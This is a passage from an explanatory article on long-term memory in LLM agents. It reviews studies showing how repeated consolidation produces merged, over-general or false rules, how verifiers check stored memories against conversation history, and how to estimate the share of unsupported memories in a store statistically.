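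The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage. GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzles on every attempt, so a set of puzzles it has just solved includes some lucky successes. Zhang and colleagues later ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least half the time without a memory.

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles | Average solved per run | Solved in at least one of ten runs |
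|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The average fell by 20 points, less than half the drop in the first experiment but still well beyond the usual variation between runs. More surprisingly, the last column shows that after one round, 11 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs, even though the average had hardly moved. A puzzle that the model solves half the time would go unsolved in all ten runs by chance only about once in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Since the average was still 55.1%, the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time (0.551 × 33 / 22). So the early memory made some puzzles easier but left the model unable to solve others. By the tenth round, most of the benefit had disappeared too.

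The gap between the two methods was also smaller in ten runs with the original 19 puzzles. The model solved 55.8% after updating its memory puzzle by puzzle and 70.0% after writing it in one pass, so the single pass also did some harm.

Newer models had some of the same trouble when they managed their own memories. Zhang and colleagues tested four such models on 50 puzzles, running each in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete whatever it had stored.

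| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues describe all four models as falling back to their no-memory level or below it, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. They also emphasize the drop from the best score, which is a biased measure because the best of several scores is usually higher than the last even if nothing has changed. GPT-5.5's best was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Their comparison of seven memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, has the same problem, since a drop measured from the peak can never be negative. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Two models lost ten points, one ended where it began, and one gained eight.

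### Merged, stripped and overfitted rules

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of mistake, and they publish many of the memories. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to turn each puzzle into a memory immediately after seeing the puzzle and its correct program. One puzzle required keeping the shapes inside a frame and erasing everything else. GPT-5.4 described this correctly in the memory, but added instructions to look for a shape outside the frame that matched one inside, and to mark the centre of the inner shape with the outer shape's colour. According to Zhang and colleagues, matching shapes and colour markers belong to two other kinds of puzzle, and none of the six kinds combined them in this way.

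The model supplied the link itself, as in "The user is flying to Berlin to meet a client". This seems to happen partly because the agent has to consolidate too early. When GPT-5.4 could choose what to keep, it took 568 puzzles to collect examples of all six kinds. When consolidation was compulsory, it had to write general rules after every eight puzzles.

A rule can also lose the condition that made it true. In ALFWorld, the text-based game, some tasks require the player to examine an object under a desk lamp. An early memory gave advice about the lamp only for those tasks. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then rewrote the memory 200 times, adding lessons from six task runs each time. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries contained some version of "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". Only eight of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp, but an agent that followed this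 advice would look for one even when its task was to put a mug in a cupboard. The largest of three models that used the memory completed 41 tasks with the original version, 22 with the last version and 19 with no memory.

The original advice was sound, but the model left out where it applied, as in the summary about the diabetes drug. A memory of this kind is unsupported even though the model added only the word "always".

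Overfitting produces rules that are too narrow. When GPT-5.4 saw puzzles of a single kind again and again, it kept solving those exact puzzles but failed simple variations of them. A memory from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, shows what such a rule can look like. It advises "picking up and testing unknown substance B" before sorting it into a box, although the same advice applies to a substance with any other label. (The tasks in ScienceWorld were varied, so a narrow stream of examples isn't the only cause of such rules.)

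An entry can also be correct but too dominant. After GPT-5.4 went through a set of 19 puzzles ten times, its memory held only one strategy: treat the largest shape as a frame, keep the shapes inside it and hollow them out. The set covered all six kinds of puzzle, but five had disappeared from the memory. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model a new puzzle in which the rule was to erase every shape of one colour. The model looked for a frame and failed all ten test grids when it had the memory, but without it wrote a few lines of code that passed all ten.

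### Rewriting entries or keeping the records

Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update to find out which part of consolidation causes the damage. In every version, the model received the same 400 puzzles in the same order, one at a time, each with its correct solution. The test used 50 new puzzles.

| What the model did with each solved puzzle | New puzzles solved |
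|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6% |
| Wrote a lesson and could rewrite old ones | 43.2% |
| Added a lesson with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added a lesson and could delete old ones, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added a lesson with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the solved puzzle, with its solution in words | 70.4% |
| Kept the solved puzzle, with its solution as a program | 76.6% |

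The gap of more than 33 points between rewriting lessons and keeping the programs must come from what the model did with the evidence, because the puzzles and solutions were the same throughout. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since padding the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered the models' scores by fewer than four points.

The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites raised the score by 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs of the version that allowed them. Hiding the old lessons added another 20 points. When the model could see its earlier lessons, it may have fitted each new puzzle to one of them instead of describing it afresh. The benefit of hiding them seems to depend on how often the model updates its memory, since it disappeared when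 the model received eight puzzles at a time. Mem0's update phase combines both risks, because the model sees similar older memories and can rewrite them.

They attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information that the model loses when it first writes a lesson. But most of the gap may come from the difference between a description and a working program, because lessons written without sight of the old ones did almost as well as complete records in ordinary language (the row for solutions in words). On these puzzles, the model seems to lose little that matters in a first summary, and the problems seem to begin when it combines several summaries.

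The household tasks gave similar results. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of the tasks without a memory and 91% with a record of every earlier run in its prompt. With lessons distilled from the same runs by three different systems, it completed between 57% and 75%. Results were mixed on AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands in simulated phone apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best there with lessons distilled by a system called ACE, scoring 74%, and scored no higher than 70% with any version of the records.

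However, the "raw" records in AppWorld were model-written prose summaries, one for each run. The comparison therefore supports keeping episodes separate more than keeping every word. The agents also had all the stored records in their prompts at once, which won't work for an assistant with years of conversations.

### Less useful or untrue

A falling score shows that a memory has become less useful, but not that it contains anything false. Several of the published examples harm performance without making a false claim.

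In one experiment, GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a single puzzle, which was to recolour the largest shape. After the first round, the notes still included "max size" as an example of what to measure. After the fiftieth, the instruction was to find the maximum of a "derived per-object numeric attribute". This is true of the puzzle, but a solver can no longer tell from the notes that the attribute is size. The notes lost detail but gained no invented detail, so this example meets only half of the loss-of-detail test.

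Another harmful entry came from a shopping agent with eight stored routines. The eighth was to turn to the next page of results when the first page had no good match, and to keep going until something suitable appeared. The routine had no test for what counted as suitable, and the agent kept turning pages. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the routine, GPT-5.4-mini's page turns fell from 421 to 181 over 50 shopping tasks, and its perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14. They ran each version only once, though a second model's perfect purchases also rose, from 18 to 23.

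In one example, the agent did clearly invent a rule. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts at puzzles as well as its successes, hoping it would use the failures to remove bad entries from its memory. After 200 puzzles, its memory held five entries. Two of them described the same rule, that in "glyph-like objects" made of strokes, like letters, one stroke had to shift sideways to "normalize the glyph". No puzzle followed this rule. Zhang and colleagues traced it to failed programs that repeatedly erased the leftmost cell in a row.

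The model apparently treated its own wrong guess as evidence and explained it by drawing on something familiar, how letters are built from strokes. A failed attempt became a rule, much as hopes and rumours can become facts when a model condenses them. This is the study's closest example of human-like false recall. However, the faulty code was in the text the model read, so only the explanation passes the absence test. A single case also can't pass the excess test, which requires rules about lettering to appear more often than equally baseless rules about, say, musical notes.

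Zhang and colleagues write that the stores accumulate "assertions that were never true", but they don't count them. In one experiment, a model judge sorted memories into normal, over-general, over-specific and garbage, but none of these labels separates false memories from useless ones. One memory labelled garbage was the correct statement that building an electrical circuit doesn't help in making s'mores. It should be possible to count false memories for the puzzles, because the rules are known. Researchers could compare each entry with the six ways of choosing shapes and the seven changes, and check whether invented combinations become more common with each round.

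The evidence is stronger that the model relies too heavily on what it has stored. Zhang and colleagues took a memory that had gone through ten rounds and used a program to search for a prompt that would help the model perform better with it. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. The memory itself had not changed, so part of the damage came from how confidently the model applied it. This fits the firmness test, although the model was as firm about sound but irrelevant strategies as about false ones.

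### False beliefs on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues studied agents with no assigned task. They put 13 copies of a Claude Opus 4.7 agent on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights. Each agent did as it liked for 30 hours. Every hour the island and the agent's context reset, and only the agent's files carried over. One file logged events, and another held what the agent believed about the island and how to do things there.

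Most of what the agents learned was useful. In a one-hour test afterwards, eight of the 13 built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of 13 agents with empty memories. But in a test of who could build the tallest tower, two of the experienced agents reached only four blocks, fewer than any of the agents with empty memories.

One of the weakest builders, agent 7, had written that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Other agents had built towers by placing blocks, so the belief was false. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of it and ran the edited and unedited versions five times each, and the edited agent built significantly taller towers. This is stronger evidence than a falling puzzle score, because the agent improved when the researchers removed a particular false claim.

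The deletion doesn't show whether any episode had suggested the belief, but one could easily have done so. The simulator rejects a placement if the target is more than seven metres away or if something already occupies the spot, so an agent that misjudged the height of a stack might see several failures in a row. "Placing doesn't stack blocks reliably" would then be a lesson from real failures that left out the conditions that caused them, like the rule about the desk lamp. If no placement had failed before the agent wrote the note, the belief would look much more like an invention. An inspector could check by searching the simulator's complete record of actions for failed placements before the belief first appeared.

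Agent 12 drew its false belief from its own position readings. Its notes marked as "verified" that a jump raised it by only about 0.02 metres, but Agent 9's notes describe a jump more than six metres high. Agent 12 may have read its position just before takeoff or just after landing. Such timing would produce the same readings, so they were not enough to verify the claim. The agent also wrote "Climbing is a dead end" and advised itself not to waste time trying. In 30 hours it never stood on a raised platform, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

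Agents did correct some of their false beliefs. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. The two agents ran on the same model, and the difference was that agent 9 tested its belief again.

One agent's explanation of the ring's flight is the closest match for a schema. The ring seemed to travel unusually far, and the agent concluded that its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation contains no aerodynamics, and the apparent advantage came from comparing measurements that weren't comparable. The explanation fits what people know about flying discs, but nothing the agent observed involved air. The memory about Sam's drawing went wrong in the same way.

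The agents' instructions may have made such errors more likely to last. The rules for the knowledge file required agents to mark uncertainty and separate hypotheses from verified facts, but their character description told them to have strong opinions and stop hedging. The rules also banned dates and references to sessions from the knowledge file, which removed the link between a belief and the events behind it. At the start of each session, an agent saw all its beliefs but only a one-line summary of each event. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the character description and found no clear difference in their range of activities, but that comparison doesn't show whether their beliefs were more accurate.

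### Sound lessons in the wrong place

Some researchers use "false memory" for a different problem. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has a false memory when a lesson that worked on past tasks does much worse on a new one:

score on the new task ≪ average score on the remembered tasks

One of their examples is a driving system that learned in the United States and then has to drive in the United Kingdom. Its memories of driving on the right are accurate and well supported, and they lead to accidents only because the agent applies them where traffic keeps left. Under the support-based definition, the memory "In the United States, traffic keeps right" is sound wherever the car is, but "Traffic keeps right" is unsupported even before the car leaves America, because the claim has no limits and the episodes all come from one country.

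Tran and colleagues built a method called FAME to detect these failures before the agent answers. It puts the same remembered examples in front of two questions, an ordinary one and a hypothetical one such as driving in Britain, and measures how the model's internal activity differs between them:

drift = average of [activity with the hypothetical question − activity with the ordinary question]

A large drift is a warning sign if the lesson should still apply. But when the new situation calls for a different answer, too little drift suggests that the agent is still following its old habits. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which response is right for each question.

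FAME scored between 76.2% and 96.7% on its three types of false memory. Each score is the chance that FAME ranks a randomly chosen false case above a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would score 50%. FAME needs access to the model's internal activity, so a developer who only sends requests to a company's model couldn't use it.

The memories in FAME are sets of questions with their answers, not general statements that a model has distilled from them. A set can therefore count as a false memory even if every item in it is correct. Keeping the original episodes avoids errors from rewriting them, but an agent can still use those episodes in the wrong setting, for example by applying American driving experience in London.

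## Checking one memory against the history behind it

A log of every action would show whether agent 7 ever had reason to believe that placing blocks doesn't stack them. An assistant's episodes can serve the same purpose, and a developer can build this check into the step that writes memories. Before a proposed memory is admitted to the store, a verifier checks it against the history. The verifier is a model or procedure that judges whether given evidence supports a memory.

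### From the episodes to a decision

One of Liu and Zhao's example memories was "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." Suppose that in the history behind it, the user wrote "I got the job! I start in May" in March and "We've finally moved to Boston" in June.

Nobody can check a memory against the messages it came from unless those messages still exist. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that stores user messages unchanged before a model extracts anything from them. Users must still be able to delete their messages. Provenance links between memories and messages help with deletion too, because they show which memories lose their support when a user deletes a message.

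The writing model cites the messages it used, in this case those from March and June. But suppose the user also wrote in April, "The new office is in Boston, so we're leaving Denver." A verifier that checked only the cited messages would wrongly reject the memory, so it also has to search the rest of the earlier conversation, as Liu and Zhao did in their audit. If the search reaches its size limit without finding support, they call the memory unresolved instead of unsupported, because a supporting message may have ranked just too low to be included.

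The next step is to split the memory into its obligations, here the move, the new job and the causal link between them. The verifier then checks each one by textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a person reading it would conclude that the statement is very probably true. "We've finally moved to Boston" entails that the user moved there, contradicts "The user still lives in Denver", and is neutral about why they moved. The neutral label is the important one because most unsupported memories don't contradict anything in the record.

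In Liu and Zhao's audit, asking a model separate yes-or-no questions gave steadier results than asking it to choose such a label directly. When they reworded the instructions, agreement was 0.81 to 0.91 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.69 to 0.78 for labels chosen directly.

With the April message, the verifier can admit the memory as written. Without it, there are three other options:

- Reword it. "The user has a new job and moved to Boston" drops the unsupported cause and keeps the rest.
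- Mark it as an inference, as in "The user may have moved to Boston for the new job." The doubt belongs in the sentence itself, because Kwon found that a separate "unverified" label had little effect on some models.
- Reject it, if nothing useful remains once the unsupported part is gone.

Rewording can introduce new errors. Dropping the cause is safe because the shorter sentence follows from the longer one. Changing "Sharon is building an academy" to "Sharon plans to build an academy" makes a different claim, though it looks equally cautious. The new claim needs its own evidence because, as Liu and Zhao point out, a completed action doesn't generally entail a planned one.

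### True parts and a false link

Suppose the April message doesn't exist and the verifier checks only whether the user moved and whether the user has a new job. Both claims pass, so the memory is stored with its false "because". A better model wouldn't help, since "The user moved because of the new job" and "The user moved and has a new job" produce the same two claims, and a verifier given only those claims has to give both memories the same score.

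Checking a memory against one message at a time causes the opposite mistake, which is rejecting a memory that the history supports. For example, a verifier that works this way will reject "The user has put the day first on three invoices", because only the three corrections together entail it. The verifier needs to consider the messages together, and to check the links as well as the claims.

Liu and Zhao tested several checking methods on 512 prepared memories, using the open models Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the percentage of unsupported relations that each model caught and the percentage it kept of the valid memories that needed several passages.

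| What the verifier judged | Qwen, caught | Qwen, kept | Gemma, caught | Gemma, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole memory at once | 60.8 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| Each claim separately | 16.5 | 74.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Each claim, relation and qualification separately | 29.1 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 76.9 |
| A list of claims and links, judged together | 59.5 | 94.9 | not given | 0 |

Gemma's zero is expected, since the verifier is never given the link. Qwen's 16.5% probably reflects a general tendency to reject memories, since it also rejected a quarter of the valid ones in that row. The prompt for judging the whole memory included an instruction that the evidence must support a relation itself as well as each side of it, which gave that method some advantage.

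No method was reliable on both models. The list of claims and links gave Qwen its best balance, but with it Gemma rejected all 39 valid memories that needed several passages. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. When Liu and Zhao used the best of nine prompt variants for each method, the gap between three of the methods on Qwen narrowed from about 25 points to 2, although checking claims separately still did worse.

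False links were especially hard to reject when the supporting facts were spread over several episodes. In 70 sets of matched examples, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid memories with spread-out evidence when it judged each memory as a whole, and 11.4% when the prompt also listed the obligations. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox, because many valid memories also depend on evidence from several episodes.

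They then replaced the plausible facts with unrelated conversation of the same length, in the same positions. Qwen had accepted 65% to 88% of the invalid memories, depending on the method, and now accepted 0% to 10%. Distance and length therefore can't explain the error by themselves. The low figures show little about Qwen's ability, though, because a verifier should easily reject a memory about Boston when the evidence never mentions Boston. More importantly, Qwen usually accepted a connection between the job and the move when the evidence merely mentioned both. GPT-4.1 similarly accepted false pairs of familiar objects and places.

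Qwen's decisions did depend on the evidence. When Liu and Zhao removed every passage that supported a valid memory, 88% to 100% of its decisions changed to rejection. When they added an explicit correction, it accepted the outdated memory in at most 1.4% of cases. It had trouble only when the record contained the elements of a claim but no statement for or against it.

### What happens to a thousand memories

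Liu and Zhao also ran verifiers on the real memories from their audit, with Llama-3.3-70B as the third model. When given the wider history, the three models accepted between 59.0% and 89.7% of the unsupported memories.

The wider history mainly helped verifiers keep valid memories with poor citations. Gemma kept 58.0% of these when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw the wider history. But more history also gives a verifier more material that makes false memories look plausible. When the prompt didn't also list the obligations, the wider history led Gemma to accept 76.9% of unsupported memories, up from 66.7%, and Llama to accept 89.7%, up from 83.3%.

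With the obligations listed, Qwen admitted 76.9% of the unsupported memories and 90.7% of the valid ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 memories and 200 are unsupported, about the share that Liu and Zhao found. Qwen would admit 154 of the 200 and 726 of the other 800. The store would have about 880 entries, and the unsupported share would be

154 / (154 + 726) = 17.5%

The same calculation for the other two models gives the following results.

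| Verifier | Unsupported memories admitted | Valid memories admitted | Valid memories lost | Unsupported share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20.0% |
| Qwen | 154 | 726 | 74 | 17.5% |
| Gemma | 118 | 751 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Llama | 177 | 779 | 21 | 18.5% |

Qwen's verifier would discard 74 good memories to remove 46 bad ones, and these figures depend on a tuned cut-off for its score. When the verifier instead used the answer to which Qwen gave the higher probability, it admitted 96% to 99% of the unsupported memories. With the tuned cut-off, it admitted 76.9% of them, compared with 84.6% for the citation-only check, but this difference could be chance because there were only 78 unsupported memories. All three models are fairly small open models, and a current frontier model might do considerably better.

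Whether 74 wrongly rejected memories are too many depends on whether the agent can still search its old conversations, which would reduce the harm. In a separate test, Liu and Zhao gave models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and then asked them questions. The distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. The effects are so large because the questions were about the exact detail that had been changed or lost.

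Checking more details can cause a verifier to reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and gave the verifier four additional true claims to check. The share of these memories that Gemma admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's share fell from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's stayed near 98%, although its confidence dropped in almost every case.

The paper calls this accumulated verification noise, but random mistakes are an unlikely explanation for Gemma's collapse. If the checks were independent, Gemma would have accepted each added claim only about 41% of the time, since (0.026 / 0.933)^¼ ≈ 0.41. Yet it admitted 93.9% of the valid real memories with their own obligations listed. Those memories had about four obligations each, so by the same calculation it accepted roughly 98% of ordinary obligations.

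The added claims came from other memories of the same conversation, but the evidence stayed the same. The passages that supported those claims may well have been missing, in which case a strict verifier had good reason to reject them. The result is still a reason to be wary of long checklists, but it may be due more to missing evidence than to the number of checks.

### Rules that match words

Some designs do not use a language model's judgment at all. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) admits a value, such as the length of a return policy, only if all its content words appear in the cited passage in the same order.

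The rule accepted all 60 supported values in the test and rejected all 179 false ones. A Qwen model acting as judge accepted 72 of the false values and rejected three of the supported ones. But the test came from only 12 source items. Its false values came from templates that inserted a negation, changed the word order or substituted a word from outside the source, and each of these changes breaks the rule almost by definition.

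The check accepts changes that keep the words in their original order. If the user writes "I'm not allergic to nuts", the value "allergic to nuts" passes because the rule allows words to be dropped. The check can also accept a value that attaches a fact to the wrong person. Given "I moved to Boston. My sister stayed in Denver because of the new job", it would accept "moved to Boston because of the new job". Cui and colleagues state that their check doesn't establish who did what, or whether the source is true.

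In Joshi's system, a proposed memory has to share enough wording with its source, and any exact values, such as dates, prices and web addresses, have to match. The person it describes must appear in the source or already be known. The memory must also keep any negation or uncertainty in the source, which should stop the error about the nuts and catch a rumour that has been recorded as fact.

In an audit, these rules rejected 11 of 132 proposed memories, mostly for too little overlap or for invented values. Joshi doesn't report how many of the 121 accepted memories were wrong. Of the proposed memories, 67.4% contained no exact value to check, and only 59 of the 2,541 facts in the main experiment's store contained one. The rule about exact values would help catch an invented date like those Kwon found in Mem0, but it can't check a sentence about Sharon's supportive friends.

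### Evidence and belief in separate places

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, start from the problem psychologists call source monitoring, or telling what one observed from what one inferred or imagined. Their system, MemIR, stores three main types of item. Spans are exact words from the conversation, cues such as names and times help the system find stored items, and claims are statements of fact. Every claim must cite at least one span, and the agent can use only claims as facts when it answers a question.

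The separation makes an audit easier because an inspector can always find the original words, but it doesn't guarantee that those words support the claim. Jin and colleagues describe no separate check that the cited messages entail the claim, so "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" could cite the messages from March and June and satisfy the format.

The instructions for writing claims also work against source monitoring. They tell the model to avoid sentences built around "said" or "asked" and to write "the underlying fact" instead. The model would then turn "Alice said she is now an admin" into "Alice is now an admin", although the span would still show that the information came from Alice. The instructions also say that missing a concrete fact is usually worse than keeping a nearby one, which encourages the model to write more.

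Jin and colleagues tested how well MemIR answers questions but didn't count unsupported claims. Their most relevant result is on questions that the history can't answer. MemIR failed on most of these in one benchmark, but it scored 37.5%, compared with 25% for the best of five other systems.

### Verifiers that ask a model

*Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ProMem, a system that filters memories by entailment. ProMem matches each proposed memory to the most relevant message, and a small model trained on entailment checks whether the message entails the memory. If it doesn't, a language model splits the memory into single facts and the small model checks each one. A language model then corrects or discards the facts that fail.

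This step flagged 108 of 1,284 items (8.4%) when GPT-4o-mini did the extraction and 348 of 2,199 (15.8%) when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did. Turning the step off increased the share of hallucinated answers from 17.4% to 21.4%. Accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but this HaluMem score is generous because it leaves out many memories that aren't on the reference list.

ProMem's main weakness is that it uses a single message as evidence for each memory. If a valid memory depends on several messages together, ProMem would probably send it to be split and corrected, which could remove what made it useful. Splitting also means that a causal link between facts isn't checked separately, since each fact may contain only one piece of information.

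ProMem checks links between events in a separate step, which also has weaknesses. Its prompt lets the model propose links with strong support from "common sense or the event context". The model then writes a question to test each link, and one example in its instructions is "Why did the user choose to learn PyTorch?" The question assumes that the user had a reason, which may lead the model to supply one. If the model can answer from the stored events alone, ProMem treats the link as already clear and doesn't check it against the conversation. The link isn't stored, but a model may still make the same guess when it later reads the two events.

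*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asks a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the context supports a proposed fact. The system admits the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7. In the test, half of the proposed facts were false. Zhang and Li made these by changing one detail in a fact from a real conversation, such as Sweden to Germany.

After filtering with Qwen2.5-32B, 34.1% of the admitted facts were false in one set of conversations and 36.7% in another. In the first set, the system admitted about 15 of 50 false facts and rejected 42% of the correct ones. In the second, it admitted about 22 of 41 false facts and rejected 7% of the correct ones. On short synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the admitted facts were false. Zhang and Li treat that result as an upper limit on how well the system performs, and they recommend it more for documents and tool results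 than for long conversations.

The rates from the first set would reduce the earlier example's 1,000 memories to 524, of which 11.5% would be unsupported. That is the lowest unsupported share in the comparison, but 336 valid memories would be lost. The comparison is only rough because Zhang and Li planted their errors. They had also put the correct facts into memory before the test, and the verifier searched that memory for evidence. It could therefore check a false "Germany" against the correct "Sweden", whereas memory usually holds no correct fact that contradicts an invented entry about a new subject.

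### Errors that sound right every time

Asking five times helps only if the model's mistakes vary. Each score can be thought of as

score = actual support + shared bias + random error

Averaging *K* scores divides the typical size of the random error by √*K*, but the shared bias remains. Suppose a conversation leaves it open whether Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son, so the right score is 0.5. Suppose also that the model's knowledge of families adds 0.3 to every score. The average will be close to 0.8 with either five questions or five hundred, so the system will admit the memory.

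Zhang and Li recognize this limit, writing that a model may consistently approve claims that are plausible but wrong. Their results also suggest that repeating the question does little. On the synthetic texts, asking ten times instead of once reduced the false share from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen and left it at 0.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. In their main experiments, the same model wrote and checked the memories, so if it wrote a plausible guess into a memory, it would probably also approve that guess when checking.

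The other designs differ in how they would treat "Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son". Their published tests don't count such errors separately, so this comparison rests on how each design works:

- MemTxn would reject the memory if "son" were part of the stored value, since neither parent used the word. It would also reject most reasonable inferences, because these usually need words that the user never wrote.
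- Eywa might well admit it. The names match, and there is no date, price or negation to compare.
- MemIR would admit it as long as the model cited a message about Johnny.
- ProMem has a better chance of catching it than the other designs that rely on a model's judgment. Its entailment model is separate from the model that writes the memories, and the final prompt says to discard any "unsupported inference not mentioned in the dialogue". But both models may have learned the same things about families.

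A false link between two true statements is even harder to catch, because the history can support both statements without supporting the link. One remedy is to make the verifier cite evidence for the link itself. Liu and Zhao's labeling models had to list the smallest set of passages that established each obligation. For the move to Boston, the April message would qualify, but the messages from March and June would not. A verifier that had to quote a passage giving the reason for the move would be less likely to accept the memory just because the job and the move both appear in the history. It could still quote an irrelevant passage, so a second model or a person would have to check the quotation.

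The agent can also ask the user a question such as "Did you move to Boston for the new job?" The answer would become an episode that directly supports or contradicts the memory. An agent can't ask about every entry, but it could ask when a memory contains a cause, a family relationship or a diagnosis that no passage states.

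## Auditing a whole memory store

A store can hold thousands of memories, and checking one shows little about the rest. To estimate what share is unsupported, a developer can have people compare a random sample of memories with the history behind each one, then calculate the estimate's margin of error.

### Four hundred memories read by people

Suppose people check 400 randomly drawn memories and find that 80 of them (20%) are unsupported. The 95% margin of error is

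1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points, so the share in the whole store probably lies between 16% and 24%. The size of the store hardly matters, but halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. Some memories will also stay undecided, as nine of the 400 did in Liu and Zhao's audit. The unsupported share is 19.5% if all nine are counted as supported and 21.8% if they are all counted as unsupported. An auditor can report both figures instead of dropping the undecided memories.

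Memories from the same user aren't independent either, since one misread joke can cause errors in several of them. If the 400 memories come from 20 users with 20 each, and memories from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large and the margin of error grows to 6.7 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons between reviews, and an auditor could resample whole users in the same way.

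### Why a weak verifier can't do the counting

Reading 400 histories is slow, so a developer might prefer to run a verifier over the store and count what it flags. Liu and Zhao's Qwen verifier, with its tuned cut-off, flagged 23.1% of the unsupported memories and 9.3% of the valid ones. If *u* is the unsupported share, it will flag

flagged share = 0.231 × *u* + 0.093 × (1 − *u*)

A store with no unsupported memories would have 9.3% of its entries flagged, and a store with nothing else would have 23.1%. The whole range from 0% to 100% is squeezed into 13.8 points. Solving for *u* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

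*u* = (flagged share − 0.093) / (0.231 − 0.093)

If 20% of the store is unsupported, the verifier should flag 12.06% of memories, and the formula converts that back to 20%. But the formula also enlarges the random error. With 400 memories, the flagged share has a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and dividing by 0.138 increases it to 23 points. The estimate is then 20%, plus or minus 23 points, which is compatible with a store that has no unsupported memories. The verifier would flag about 48 of the 400 memories in this store and about 37 in a store with no unsupported memories, and chance alone typically changes such counts by six or seven.

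That margin assumes that the developer knows the two error rates exactly, but the rates come from only 78 unsupported and 313 valid memories. Accounting for this with Lee and colleagues' variance formula raises the margin for 400 memories to about 33 points, and running the verifier on more memories can't bring it below about 23 points. If the rates were known exactly, running the verifier on about 14,000 memories would match the precision of 400 human labels.

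The next table repeats the simpler calculation, with known error rates, for all three verifiers.

| Verifier | Unsupported memories flagged | Valid memories flagged | Margin with 400 memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.1% | 9.3% | 23 points |
| Gemma | 41.0% | 6.1% | 9 points |
| Llama | 11.5% | 2.6% | 23 points |

The important quantity is the gap between the two rates, called Youden's *J*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's output and applying them to another's. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing rates this way produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A developer who changes the model that writes memories therefore needs new human labels before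 comparing the new store with the old one.

A verifier that flags nothing does not show that a memory store is free of unsupported beliefs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines models that judge customer transactions, points out that no correction can recover the true rate of problems from a judge that never flags any.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study prediction-powered inference, which combines the two kinds of labels. It takes the verifier's flagged share for the large set and subtracts the verifier's average error on the human-labeled sample. They prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. With Qwen's error rates, 400 human labels and a very large store, their formulas give a margin of 4.6 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. A tuned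 version, which gives the verifier less weight when it is less informative, brings the margin back to 3.9 points. With Gemma's error rates, the tuned version's margin is 3.6 points.

A weak verifier is more useful for choosing which memories people should read. In a store with 20% unsupported memories, about 38% of those that Qwen flagged would be unsupported. People reading the flagged memories would find unsupported ones nearly twice as fast as people reading at random, but they couldn't use the share they found as an estimate for the whole store.

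### Planting a suggestion

A random audit can show how many memories lack support, but not why the agent wrote them. To find out why, an experimenter has to control the history. In a lure test, which uses the same logic as the word lists, the experimenter writes episodes that suggest a fact without stating it, then checks whether the fact turns up in memory.

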